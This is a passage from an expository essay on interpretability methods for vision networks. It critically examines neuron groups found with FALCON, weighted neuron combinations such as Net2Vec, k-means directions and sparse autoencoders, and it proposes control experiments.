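The MoCo images closely match the words in these examples. This SimCLR network was a ResNet-18 with 512 final neurons, so seven of its neurons have 3,584 weights between them. If the weights followed a bell curve, only about one in 30,000 would pass the cut-off, so we would expect none of these to pass, but fourteen did. This suggests that the map relies heavily on a few neurons instead of spreading its weights evenly, although seven selected examples can't show how typical this is.

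MoCo's neuron 139 appears twice, once for komondors and once for pineapples. It may respond to something they share, such as a rough texture, or it may be polysemantic. This pattern does not establish superposition, because it can also arise when there are fewer concepts than neurons.

Suppose MoCo represented only komondors and pineapples, using three neurons. Neuron 139 has the value 1 for either, neuron 417 only for komondors, and neuron 246 only for pineapples. Several sets of weights would isolate the komondors exactly. The set with the smallest squares is

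komondor = ⅓ × neuron 139 + ⅔ × neuron 417 − ⅓ × neuron 246

For a komondor this gives ⅓ + ⅔ = 1, and for a pineapple ⅓ − ⅓ = 0. As in the table, the positive weights are on neurons 139 and 417 for komondors, and would be on 139 and 246 for pineapples. So the examples show similar content in different coordinates, and they fit redundancy or a simple rotation as well as they fit superposition.

The size of a weight is also an imperfect guide to a neuron's importance. If a MoCo neuron's values were all half as large, its weight would have to double for it to contribute the same amount. Many small weights below the cut-off could also contribute more together than the two or three large ones. One way to check is to set the weights below the cut-off to zero and measure how well the remaining neurons predict the SimCLR neuron on new images.

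A poor linear fit between two networks doesn't show that they learned different concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Liu and colleagues of networks that store concepts in superposition. Two networks with exactly the same concepts can arrange the overlaps among those concepts differently. Linear regression from one network to the other may then give them a lower similarity score than two networks that share only some of their concepts.

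## Groups of neurons that are strongly active together

When one neuron responds to several unrelated things, a second neuron can help tell them apart. For example, DINO's neuron 763 responds to both fly agaric mushrooms and coral, and neuron 1927 responds to both rockets and morel mushrooms. When Kalibhat and colleagues looked only at photographs that strongly activate both neurons, they found just the texture of morels. Photographs that strongly activate both neuron 763 and a third neuron, 1007, show the patterns of coral reefs.

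They conclude that neurons are easier to interpret in groups, and that groups can explain "a much larger portion of the representation space". The examples illustrate the first claim well, but the second holds only in a limited sense unless one lowers the threshold α.

### Finding the groups

The algorithm goes through the 50,000 probe images as follows:

1. For each photograph, list every neuron whose scaled value exceeds α.
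2. Put photographs with exactly the same list into one group.
3. Drop every group with ten photographs or fewer.
4. Average the cosine similarities between the CLIP vectors of a group's photographs, and keep the group if the average exceeds a second threshold, γ.

The invented example below has three neurons and a γ of 0.6.

| Neurons above α | Photographs | What they show | Average similarity | Outcome |
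|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 25 | Fly agarics, corals | 0.50 | Dropped, too varied |
| B only | 20 | Rockets, morels | 0.45 | Dropped, too varied |
| A and B | 14 | Morels | 0.75 | Kept |
| A and C | 12 | Coral reefs | 0.72 | Kept |
| A, B and C | 4 | Various | not computed | Dropped, too few |

A list can contain a single neuron, so some "groups" are just one neuron on the photographs where nothing else exceeds α.

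Each photograph belongs to exactly one group. The DINO examples seem to follow a looser rule, since Kalibhat and colleagues describe them as photographs that activate both neurons, regardless of which other neurons are active. Under that rule, the group for A and B would have 18 photographs instead of 14.

Requiring identical lists makes the groups sensitive to small differences in activation. DINO's threshold is 0.14, so if a minor neuron has a value of 0.141 for one photograph of a reef and 0.139 for another, the two photographs go into different groups. The algorithm can therefore split the images of a clear concept into groups that are all too small to keep.

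The similarity average also favours small groups, because the published pseudocode compares each photograph with itself as well as with the others. If a group has n photographs and different photographs have an average similarity of s, the computed average is

s + (1 − s) / n

With s = 0.6, this gives 0.636 for 11 photographs and 0.602 for 200. A γ of 0.62 would keep the first group and drop the second, even though the photographs in both are equally alike. Kalibhat and colleagues don't give the value of γ they used.

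### Describing a group in words

FALCON describes a group much as it describes a single neuron, with two changes. It crops each photograph to the area where the heat maps of all the group's neurons overlap. For contrast, it selects photographs on which every neuron in the group has a low value but the other neurons have values close to those on the group's photographs. The words it found for the DINO pairs include "false morel" and "anemone, sea, fish". For one pair, no photograph met the conditions for contrast, so this step couldn't remove any words.

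Cropping to the overlap makes sense if both neurons respond to the same part of the picture, but two neurons can also be active together because each responds to a different thing in it. Kalibhat and colleagues show a photograph of a laptop in which one SimCLR neuron responds to the screen and another to the keyboard. The photographs that activate both neurons may well all show laptops, but the heat maps could overlap only in a strip around the hinge.

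The best way to find out whether neuron 1927 adds anything to neuron 763 would be to compare morels with photographs that activate 763 but not 1927, such as fly agarics. FALCON's contrast step leaves these out because it requires both neurons to have low activation. "Mushroom" can therefore stay on the list even if it fits the morels and the fly agarics equally well, in which case it doesn't describe what 1927 contributes.

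### How many groups there are

Kalibhat and colleagues count the interpretable groups in six ResNet-50 networks and the distinct words and phrases that FALCON produced for them. These counts exclude DINO. The last column repeats the approximate number of neurons that pass the single-neuron threshold.

| Network | Interpretable groups | Distinct concepts | Concepts found in no other network | Neurons that pass alone |
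|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 293 | 676 | 210 | 449 |
| BYOL | 281 | 477 | 116 | 525 |
| MoCo | 271 | 559 | 159 | 362 |
| SimSiam | 249 | 578 | 160 | 164 |
| SwAV | 182 | 417 | 128 | 123 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 91 | 183 | 39 | 14 |

A "concept" here is a word. The most frequent words are "white", "head", "brown", "face" and "eye", which are all general. Most networks have about two distinct words per group. FALCON found the more specific words "Weimaraner" and "eel" only for the supervised network.

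Kalibhat and colleagues take the unshared words as a sign that each kind of training captures some properties that the others miss. That may be right, but two runs of the same training method would also produce somewhat different lists, since a word counts only if it appears in the selected captions and scores high enough. Training each network a second time would show how much of the difference is noise.

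Most groups are small. In the six self-supervised networks, including DINO, a large share contain one or two neurons, and the largest contain nine. SimCLR and MoCo can't produce a group of nine at their original threshold of 0.34, because at most eight neurons can exceed it on one photograph.

The supervised network's 91 groups are hard to explain at its original threshold. Only about 14 neurons pass that threshold, and the groups can contain no others. Fourteen neurons can form enough combinations, but each of the 91 groups would need more than ten photographs of its own. Kalibhat and colleagues don't state which α they used for the group counts, but I suspect it was lower, at least for this network.

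These counts are not shares, so they can't be compared directly with the 20% figure. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million possible pairs and far more possible larger groups, so dividing 293 by the number of possible groups would not be very informative. The share of photographs that fall into an interpretable group would be more useful. That share is at least 6.4% for SimCLR (293 × 11 / 50,000) and at least 2.0% for the supervised network, but the true shares could be much higher.

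*PolySAE* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a representation from a few active directions out of a large learned set, and *PolySAE* adds terms for pairs of directions that are active together. Of the 70,000 pairs evaluated, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 for interpretability. Because these are pairs of learned directions in language models, the 12% isn't an estimate for pairs of neurons in a vision network.

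### Why groups add no neurons at the same threshold

Suppose neuron i belongs to a group that the algorithm keeps. Let I be the group's photographs and T the set of all photographs on which neuron i exceeds α. Every photograph in I has neuron i on its list, so every photograph in I is also in T. Therefore

number of photographs in T ≥ number of photographs in I > 10

and neuron i already passes the single-neuron test. In the invented example, neuron A belongs to a group of 14 photographs, and it exceeds α on those 14 and 41 others.

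A neuron that passes alone may not belong to any interpretable group. For example, it could exceed α on 50 photographs, but with five different sets of neurons on ten photographs each. None of those groups would have enough photographs to keep. At the same α, interpretable groups therefore contain no more neurons than pass alone.

Groups can still help with neurons that pass the threshold but have no clear meaning. For example, neuron 763's pairs with 1927 and 1007 explain some of the photographs that activate it. If we count a neuron as explained only when its photographs are recognisably related, groups could raise the share of neurons explained, but not above the share that passes the threshold. Groups also give more specific descriptions, since "morel" and "coral reef" are more informative than a mixed set of mushrooms and corals.

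Covering more of the layer requires a lower α, which Kalibhat and colleagues suggest. They argue that groups remain clear at a lower threshold while single neurons don't. This is plausible, because requiring more than one neuron to pass can make up for the lower threshold. But lowering α also lets more single neurons pass, so a fair comparison would use the same lower α for both and count how many neurons have related photographs on their own and how many only in a group. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

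### How much clarity comes from selection

Requiring a second neuron to be strongly active too leaves fewer photographs, and they will usually be more alike. This can happen even if the network never uses the two neurons together. Suppose neuron A's activation exceeds α on 240 photographs of four kinds, and neuron B responds to any brown, rough surface.

| What the photographs show | A above α | 42 of these at random | A and B above α |
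|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 60 | 11 | 30 |
| Corals | 60 | 11 | 6 |
| Rockets | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Water towers | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| Chance that two photographs show the same kind | 25% | 23% | 53% |

Requiring B to be active makes the remaining photographs more alike than removing the same number at random would, because B, like nearly any neuron, responds more often to some kinds of photograph than to others. The pair now looks like a mushroom detector with some errors, although B has no particular connection to mushrooms.

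Striking examples are easy to find because there are so many possible pairs. In a hypothetical layer of 2,048 neurons, each neuron is randomly assigned five of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and exceeds α only on the 50 photographs of each. Two of the 250 photographs that activate a neuron show the same class only about 20% of the time. But about 52,000 pairs of neurons have a class in common, and over 99% of these have exactly one, so the photographs that activate both neurons in such a pair all show the same class.

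The pairs in this layer carry information, since one can use them to identify the class. But their clarity doesn't show that training paired these particular neurons. Showing that would require DINO's pairs to be clearer than pairs from a random draw like this one.

Neuroscientists have also had to work out whether groups of cells fire together only by chance. *Bayesian Learning of Loglinear Models for Neural Connectivity* (2013) analyses recordings of 6 to 16 neurons in the cortex of rhesus monkeys and describes a search for joint firing patterns that occur more often than chance would predict. A fixed minimum of 11 photographs doesn't test for this. If two unrelated neurons each exceed α on 1,000 of the 50,000 photographs, we should expect both to exceed it on 1,000 × 1,000 / 50,000, or 20, photographs. The similarity filter would probably remove most such coincidences, so the results depend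 heavily on how good that filter is.

The filter and the captioning step both use CLIP. If a group's photographs have nearly the same CLIP vector, CLIP will tend to match them with the same captions, and words that recur across the photographs get high Word Scores. The selected groups therefore score high partly because of how the algorithm selected them. The overlap between the two steps isn't complete, because the filter appears from the pseudocode to compare whole photographs, while FALCON captions crops. Kalibhat and colleagues mention LPIPS, another measure of visual similarity, as a possible replacement for CLIP in the filter.

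### Whether the network reads neurons jointly

The selection objection would matter less if later layers do respond to combinations of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives a hypothetical example in which one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars can add their values and activate only if the total is high enough. Only car wheels activate both neurons, so the later neuron responds to wheels and not to the other objects.

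A ReLU can do this in one step. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(x + y − 1)

is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe how a layer can run many such calculations on shared neurons. In their example, neurons 4 and 10 both calculate whether inputs 3 and 6 are on. Other pairs of inputs use other sets of neurons, and the sets can overlap a little. A single neuron then responds to several combinations, but a whole set is active mainly for one.

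Adler and colleagues found these patterns in the weights of small trained networks much more often than expected by chance. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer and learned logical formulas, though one learned a one-dimensional version of a vision task. This is good evidence that training can produce groups of neurons with a joint meaning, but it doesn't show how common such groups are in a ResNet-50.

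The argument is weaker for the final layer, because a linear classifier only adds the neurons' weighted values. If two neurons both have a weight of 1, a photograph with values of 0.15 and 0.15 gets 0.30 added to its class score, and so does a photograph with values of 0.30 and 0. Only the first photograph belongs to the joint group at DINO's threshold, but the two neurons contribute the same amount to both scores. During training, SimCLR adds a small network with a ReLU after the final layer, and this network could respond to combinations that a later linear classifier can't.

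A high threshold may miss a combination of neurons even when the network uses one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examined neurons in language models that respond to the phrase "social security". Three of these neurons also respond to many other inputs, possibly more strongly, but their sum separates the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations tested. An algorithm that keeps only each neuron's most extreme values could miss the phrase entirely, because the three neurons' values for it are only moderately high.

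Some evidence from language models also suggests that networks often add neurons' contributions instead of requiring all of them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of 12 neurons by copying their values from one input to another and measuring the change in the model's answer. A few of the neurons were usually enough to produce the effect. It grew smoothly as more were included, and in many cases two separate parts of a group could each produce it. If all 12 neurons had been required, leaving one out would have removed the effect.

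### Controls that would settle the matter

Several comparisons would show how much of the clarity is specific to the groups:

- **Random groups.** Pair neuron 763 with randomly chosen neurons that leave the same number of photographs as 1927 does, and compare how alike the photographs are.
- **Random directions.** Replace both neurons with random directions, and set the thresholds so that equally many photographs exceed both. If these sets are just as clear, the neurons themselves aren't special.
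- **Nearest neighbours.** Take one photograph from the group and the photographs whose whole vectors are most similar to it. If this set is as coherent as the group, the list of active neurons adds little to ordinary similarity.
- **New photographs.** Find the groups and write their descriptions on the validation set, then test them on other images. In the 1.28 million training photographs, a group of 11 should have roughly 280 members.
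- **Another similarity measure.** Select the groups with CLIP, but judge them with people or with a model that never learned from captions.

No study appears to have run this set of controls on the groups that Kalibhat and colleagues found. They checked whether FALCON's words for several DINO neurons fit the photographs in another dataset, STL-10, and reported a close match, but they judged this by eye and only for single neurons. Their human studies and the later tests by Kopf and colleagues also covered only single neurons.

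In *NeurFlow*, the closest later work on vision networks, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) test how groups of neurons affect the output, which they note the earlier work left unexplored. For a target neuron in a ResNet-50 or a GoogLeNet, they find up to 16 neurons in the previous layer that affect the target most, then group those whose top image patches produce similar activity. In one late GoogLeNet layer, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off equally many random neurons had little effect.

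This shows that the selection finds important neurons, but not that they have to be read together, because the researchers chose each neuron for its own influence. A more specific test used photographs that the ResNet-50 had wrongly classified as bees. Switching off the groups for pink petals or green backgrounds changed the prediction, while switching off random neurons hardly changed it. The photographs whose "bee" score fell most when a group was switched off also showed the feature that group was supposed to represent.

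Cao and colleagues also offer an alternative to a fixed threshold, which is to divide each neuron's value by its maximum and take the geometric mean over the group. Two neurons at 0.9 score 0.9, but neurons at 0.9 and 0.01 score only about 0.09, whereas their ordinary average would be about 0.46. A high score still requires every neuron to be active, but a photograph no longer changes groups because one value falls just below a cut-off.

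Random neurons may be too easy a comparison. In one of its two studies, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes a group that had a larger effect than random neurons but showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions tested. The researchers found this by replacing the group's values with the same neurons' values from other questions. A comparable test for the bee photographs would replace the "petal" group's values with its values from other photographs, some with petals and some without.

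*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that could help with measuring similarity. It contains people's preferences between the two neurons in each of 1,000 pairs, and scores for how alike each neuron's images are according to CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. People compared the neurons in each pair with each other, not as a joint group, but one could score joint groups in the same way. DINOv2 scores might not be a fully independent measure for DINO's neurons, because the two models come from the same family of training methods.

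An untrained network would provide another baseline. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why this matters for the type of network used in language models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* makes this comparison for a vision network. It records which neurons are on or off, and counts how many switch between two images relative to the distance between the images' vectors. In the trained network, fewer switched between images of the same class than between images of different classes. This difference was small, but the untrained network did not show it. So patterns of joint activity reflect what a network has learned, at least when they include all the neurons and a neuron counts as on whenever its activity is above zero.

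The comparison with whole vectors has so far come from language models. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) represented each input by the set of sparse-autoencoder units active on it, and measured two inputs' similarity by how much their sets overlapped. Groups of text snippets with similar sets often had a clear theme, such as political conferences. But when the researchers sorted words into categories such as birds, the sets matched human categories no better than the whole vectors did, and usually a little worse. The overlap between a category's set and a member's set was also almost unrelated to people's judgments of how typical that member was.

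## Weighted combinations of neurons

A jointly active group includes an image only if every neuron in the group has a high value for it. A weighted sum is more flexible because a very high value on one neuron can make up for a low value on another, and a negative weight on one neuron can cancel another neuron's response. In the invented example below, neuron A responds to bicycle wheels and spider webs, and neuron B responds only to spider webs.

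| Image | A | B | Both at least 4 | A + B at least 9 | A − B at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel | 9 | 0 | No | Yes (9) | Yes (9) |
| Clear spider web | 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes (15) | No (1) |
| Faint spider web | 4 | 4 | Yes | No (8) | No (0) |
| Lawn | 1 | 0 | No | No (1) | No (1) |

The joint rule picks the two webs, the sum picks the wheel and the clear web, and the difference picks only the wheel. A rule that requires both neurons to be high cannot pick the wheel, because neuron B is at zero there.

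Researchers can choose the weights by fitting them to images that people have labelled with a concept, or by searching for directions without using labels and naming the directions afterwards.

### Fitting weights to labelled concepts

Earlier studies had found that most object classes need more than a few neurons. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much combinations help, for hundreds of concepts in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used Broden, the labelled pictures behind Network Dissection, and tried to reproduce the outlines of 682 concepts from each layer's maps. At each position, they calculated

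M = σ(Σ wₖ × [Aₖ > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the value of neuron k at that position, and Tₖ is a cut-off that only 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed. The square bracket equals 1 if the neuron is above its cut-off and 0 otherwise. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The position counts as part of the concept if M is above ½, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero.

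Suppose the weights for "sheep" are 1.5 for a wool neuron, 0.8 for an animal-torso neuron and −2 for a car neuron. A position that activates the wool and torso neurons scores 2.3 and counts as sheep. A woollen seat cover in a car activates the wool and car neurons and scores −0.5, so it doesn't count as sheep.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one part of the pictures and measured the overlap with the outlines on another part. They chose the best single neuron for each concept in the same way. In a second task, which covered 1,189 concepts, they used each neuron's average value instead of the cut-offs to test whether a concept appeared anywhere in the picture.

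The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron.

| Layer | Outlining the concept | Detecting it anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These shares include ties, so they don't show how large the gains were. On average, the combinations clearly outscored the best neuron, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high.

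A single neuron is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so some set of weights always matches the best neuron. When the combination did worse than the best neuron, training had failed to find such weights, usually because there were too few examples to determine them reliably. In conv5, where the combination has 256 weights, it failed at detection on 133 concepts. Of these, 103 had at most 20 training pictures, and all but one had fewer than 100.

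Outlining mostly failed for concepts that had 10 to 100 training pictures or whose objects covered less than 1% of the picture. AlexNet's conv5 map has 13 by 13 positions, so an object that small covers fewer than two of them. The fall from 91.6% to 75.7% is therefore weak evidence that single neurons become sufficient in deeper layers.

### How many neurons a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many neurons were necessary by keeping only the conv5 neurons with the largest weights and fitting new weights to them. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detection, scenes needed about 15 neurons, and performance on most other kinds of concept levelled off by about 50.

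These numbers depend on the procedure as well as the network. For parts and materials, outlining got worse when more than 8 neurons were available, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training. The neurons with the largest weights also aren't necessarily the best small set, so a more thorough search might show that fewer are enough.

Combining neurons improved the performance of self-supervised networks 5 to 6 times, compared with 2 to 4 times for supervised ones. These figures must refer to outlining, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy in the detection task, so accuracy there can at most double. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more neurons. But a ratio can also be large because the single neurons did badly. For example, an increase in overlap from 0.02 to 0.11 is more than fivefold, while a larger increase, from 0.08 to 0.24,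 is only threefold. The self-supervised networks were AlexNets trained on older tasks, such as predicting camera motion and tracking, so the result may not apply to SimCLR or DINO.

Many concepts shared their best neuron with other concepts. One neuron in conv5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests that it detected a simple property missing from the list of concepts. In conv1, about 15% of the neurons were each the best choice for at least 20 of the outlined concepts, whereas an even distribution would have given each neuron about 11.

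Combinations also worked better on ordinary examples. On many pictures of dogs, the best single neuron for "dog" had no overlap with the outline, often because it never exceeded its cut-off. When Fong and Vedaldi sorted the pictures of dogs and aeroplanes by overlap, the combinations still gave informative outlines near the bottom of the range, while the single neurons did so only near the top. This is a considerable advantage because people are much worse at predicting a neuron's response to less extreme images.

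The fitted weights can also show which concepts a network represents in similar ways. The directions for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gave a direction closest to "sky", with a similarity of only 0.17. With 256 neurons, the nearest of 682 random directions would typically score about 0.19, so this result supports such arithmetic only because "sky" is a sensible match.

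*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) repeated the comparison on six newer networks, including vision transformers. Combinations of 16 neurons did worse than combinations of all the neurons. In the last layer of an EfficientNet, an image classifier, the single neuron gave the worst outlines.

They also fitted a separate set of weights to each picture and grouped the results. In two object-detection networks, the weights for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. A single set of weights for the whole concept averages over such groups, even when only 50 to 100 pictures are available for training.

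### Reading a concept out and using it

Fitted weights can read a concept out of a layer even if the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of neurons A and B. A researcher could still fit an accurate wheel detector, because the difference A − B separates wheels from webs. But changing the values of A and B from (9, 0) to (0, 9) would change the detector's reading from 9 to −9 without changing the sum, so the network's output would stay the same.

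The weights may also detect something that often appears with the concept instead of the concept itself. If most of the labelled sheep stand on grass, a grass detector will do well at finding pictures with sheep. The outlining task partly protects against this, because the grass lies outside the sheep's outline.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against reading too much into the presence of information. For directions learned without labels, they recommend testing whether removing the direction removes the concept from the network's response, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. These tests would work equally well for fitted weights.

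### Searching without labels

Fitting weights requires someone to have thought of the concept and labelled it. Klindt and colleagues instead searched for directions automatically in an early layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between a direction's top five images. They measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which compares two images by their values inside a trained network.

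They checked LPIPS by using it to predict people's choices in the two-choice experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Its predictions scored up to 0.71 in early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions were worse in later layers, so they searched only an early layer.

K-means, which uses the centres of groups of similar images as directions, did best of the methods tested. Its directions had an average index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, and both did better than single neurons. The units are arbitrary, so the order matters more than the size of the gap. K-means has a built-in advantage, because images close to the same centre have similar activity and therefore tend to look alike.

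Klindt and colleagues also split the layer into the 128 neurons with the highest index and the 128 with the lowest. K-means found equally clear directions in both halves. So a group of neurons that look incoherent individually can contain as much clear structure as a group that look clear.

The advantage over neurons extended beyond extreme images. In a simulated version of the two-choice task, responses along the directions were easier to predict than those of neurons at every level of difficulty. The gain was largest when the simulation matched images by colour and smallest when it matched them by class label. Training changed what the directions represented. Colour predicted the responses best in untrained networks, and labels became better predictors after training.

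Klindt and colleagues also looked for what they call feature synergy, where a sparse combination of neurons is clearer than any of its parts. They tested this on pairs:

synergy(a, b) = index(a + b) − the higher of index(a) and index(b)

Each neuron was rescaled to have the same mean and spread before two were added together. Synergy is the sum's clarity score minus the score of the clearer neuron. If two neurons scored 0.5 and 0.4, a sum that scored 0.58 would have a synergy of 0.08. A sum that scored 0.45 would have a synergy of −0.05, even though it was clearer than the second neuron.

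Most of the 32,640 possible pairs had negative synergy, but a sizable fraction had positive synergy. Pairs with correlated activity did slightly better. Neurons that were already clear gained the least from a partner, partly because a high score is hard to beat.

Chance alone would produce many positive pairs, and the best pairs were selected from thousands, each scored on only five images. Scoring them again on new images would show how much of their advantage was luck. The test weighted both neurons equally, so unequal or negative weights might reveal more synergy.

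### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a whole set of directions at once. Its encoder turns a representation v into a list of values φ, one for each learned direction, most of which are zero. These values are usually called units. The decoder multiplies each direction by its value and adds up the results to give a reconstruction v̂. In the simplest version, training makes

‖v − v̂‖² + λ × Σ φᵢ

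as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of the units, which can't be negative, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

The second term favours descriptions that use few units, but these aren't always the clearest. Suppose a layer represents dogs along (1, 0) and black spots on white along (0, 1), so a Dalmatian is at (1, 1). A "dog" unit and a "spots" unit can reconstruct the Dalmatian with a value of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single "Dalmatian" unit along (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct it with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour the single unit if it is available, and the "dog" unit will stay at zero for Dalmatians.

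Barez and colleagues describe this problem, called feature absorption, in language models. A unit for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific unit responds instead. Anyone who looked only at the first unit's top examples would not notice this failure.

The penalty also makes values too small. If a unit would reconstruct an image perfectly with a value of 1, the total of reconstruction error and penalty is lowest at 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Several newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the highest values and setting the rest to zero.

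*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applies such a design to CLIP's image network, with about 20 active units per image. It scores each neuron or unit by the average similarity of pairs of images, measured with DINOv2, giving the most weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate that neuron or unit.

In each of the five layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. With no more units than the layer has neurons, the best unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73 across layers. With 64 times as many units, the best one scored 1.00 in every layer. Since scores improved even at equal width, the larger number of directions isn't the only source of the gain.

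But these scores are for the single best unit, not the average one. A wider autoencoder has more chances to produce one high-scoring unit, and a unit active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

The score also favours units that are usually at zero. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled value of 1 on 100 photographs of parrots and 0.4 on the other 49,900 photographs. If the weight of a pair is the product of its two values, pairs of parrot photographs make up only about 1/40,000 of the total weight. The neuron's score would be close to the average similarity of random photographs, even though its top 100 photographs all show parrots. A unit with the same top 100 and a value of zero elsewhere would get a very high score.

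A unit's values are easier to interpret if the unit is at zero when its concept is absent. But a neuron's top images may have something in common even if its score is 0.01.

When people chose the more coherent of two sets of strongly activating images, they agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement rose from 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. This supports the score as a measure of how alike the top images are, but it doesn't test the score over the rest of a neuron's activation range.

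At least some of the learned directions also affect what a later model does. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, uses CLIP's image network to process them. Changing the value of one unit could insert that unit's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it.

These results can't be converted into an explained share comparable with the figure of less than 20%. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many units it has, whereas the number of neurons in a layer is part of the network's design. Deleting the unclear units would raise the share of clear ones, but it would also make the reconstruction worse. A better measure would be how much of the representation's variance the clear units can reconstruct.

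### Factorising groups of neurons

The directions of a sparse autoencoder can involve every neuron in the layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for combinations of only a few neurons each. They work on language models and put the values of a layer's neurons into a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each word or word fragment in a text. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

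A ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z gives the weights of one group of neurons, and Y shows how strongly each group contributes at each point in the text. The values in Y can't be negative, so groups can only add to the total. The method keeps the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero. A neuron can belong to several groups, and no neuron has to exceed a threshold for its group to contribute.

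In tests on two language models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the groups detected concepts about as well as published sparse autoencoders. They were better than the autoencoders at steering, which means changing a model's internal values so that it writes about a chosen concept. They often matched or outperformed directions calculated from labelled examples.

An experiment on the days of the week shows how such groups can share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues identified the neurons common to all seven days and the neurons exclusive to each day. Amplifying the common neurons raised the model's scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases.

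Something similar could happen in a vision network, with some neurons shared by all dog breeds and others exclusive to each breed, but the experiment doesn't test this. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work with thousands of groups, comparable to the number of directions a sparse autoencoder can learn.

### Problems with learned directions

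Learned directions can have the same faults as neurons. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 sparse autoencoders for language models. They ranked each autoencoder's units by their average share of the total activity, because a mistaken description matters more when the unit is very active. A language model then read a description of a unit and tried to rank three examples by how strongly they activate it.

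For the most active quarter of units, the order was completely right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. Guessing would give 16.7%. The difference is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the units that matter most were also the clearest.

The most active units were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two units as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a typical autoencoder, units in the most active quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active unit.

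Some near-duplicate units respond in different contexts. One unit was active for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. Yet adding either unit's direction to the model's internal values had nearly the same effect on its output. Someone who read only the examples that most strongly activate each unit would describe two concepts, when the model may be using one.

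The results also depend on the training run. According to Barez and colleagues, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their units. Frequent, clear units tend to recur across runs, while rare ones vary more. In poorly tuned autoencoders, 10% to 50% of the units may almost never be active. A network's neurons also depend on its training run, but everyone who studies that network studies the same neurons. Two researchers who train autoencoders on it can get different lists of concepts, so a concept that appears in several runs deserves more trust.

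These findings are mostly about language models, and vision autoencoders may do better or worse. They also don't show that neurons are clearer, since Zhang and Wang did not test neurons.

Causal tests, in which researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes as expected, pose a more direct challenge. Shafran and colleagues cite four studies of language models to support the view that sparse autoencoders often fail to provide a better unit of analysis in such tests, and a fifth for contrast. A direction can therefore have more coherent top examples than a neuron without being a better unit for analyzing what the network does. Neurons also have the advantage of being exact parts of the network, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction leaves something out.

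Whether to detect a concept with a weighted combination of neurons or the best single neuron depends largely on the number of labelled images. A combination fitted to hundreds of images will usually perform better, but with only 15 or 20, the single neuron may be the safer choice because it requires selecting one neuron instead of fitting hundreds of weights.

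## Features that need several dimensions

A direction gives one number per image, and some properties don't fit on a single number line. The early layers of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) have a family of neurons that each respond mainly to curves facing one way. The way a curve faces is an angle, and angles wrap around, so a curve at 359° looks almost identical to one at 1° even though the two numbers are at opposite ends of the scale.

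The pair (cos θ, sin θ) avoids this by placing the angles on a circle. The last column below shows an invented neuron tuned to 90°.

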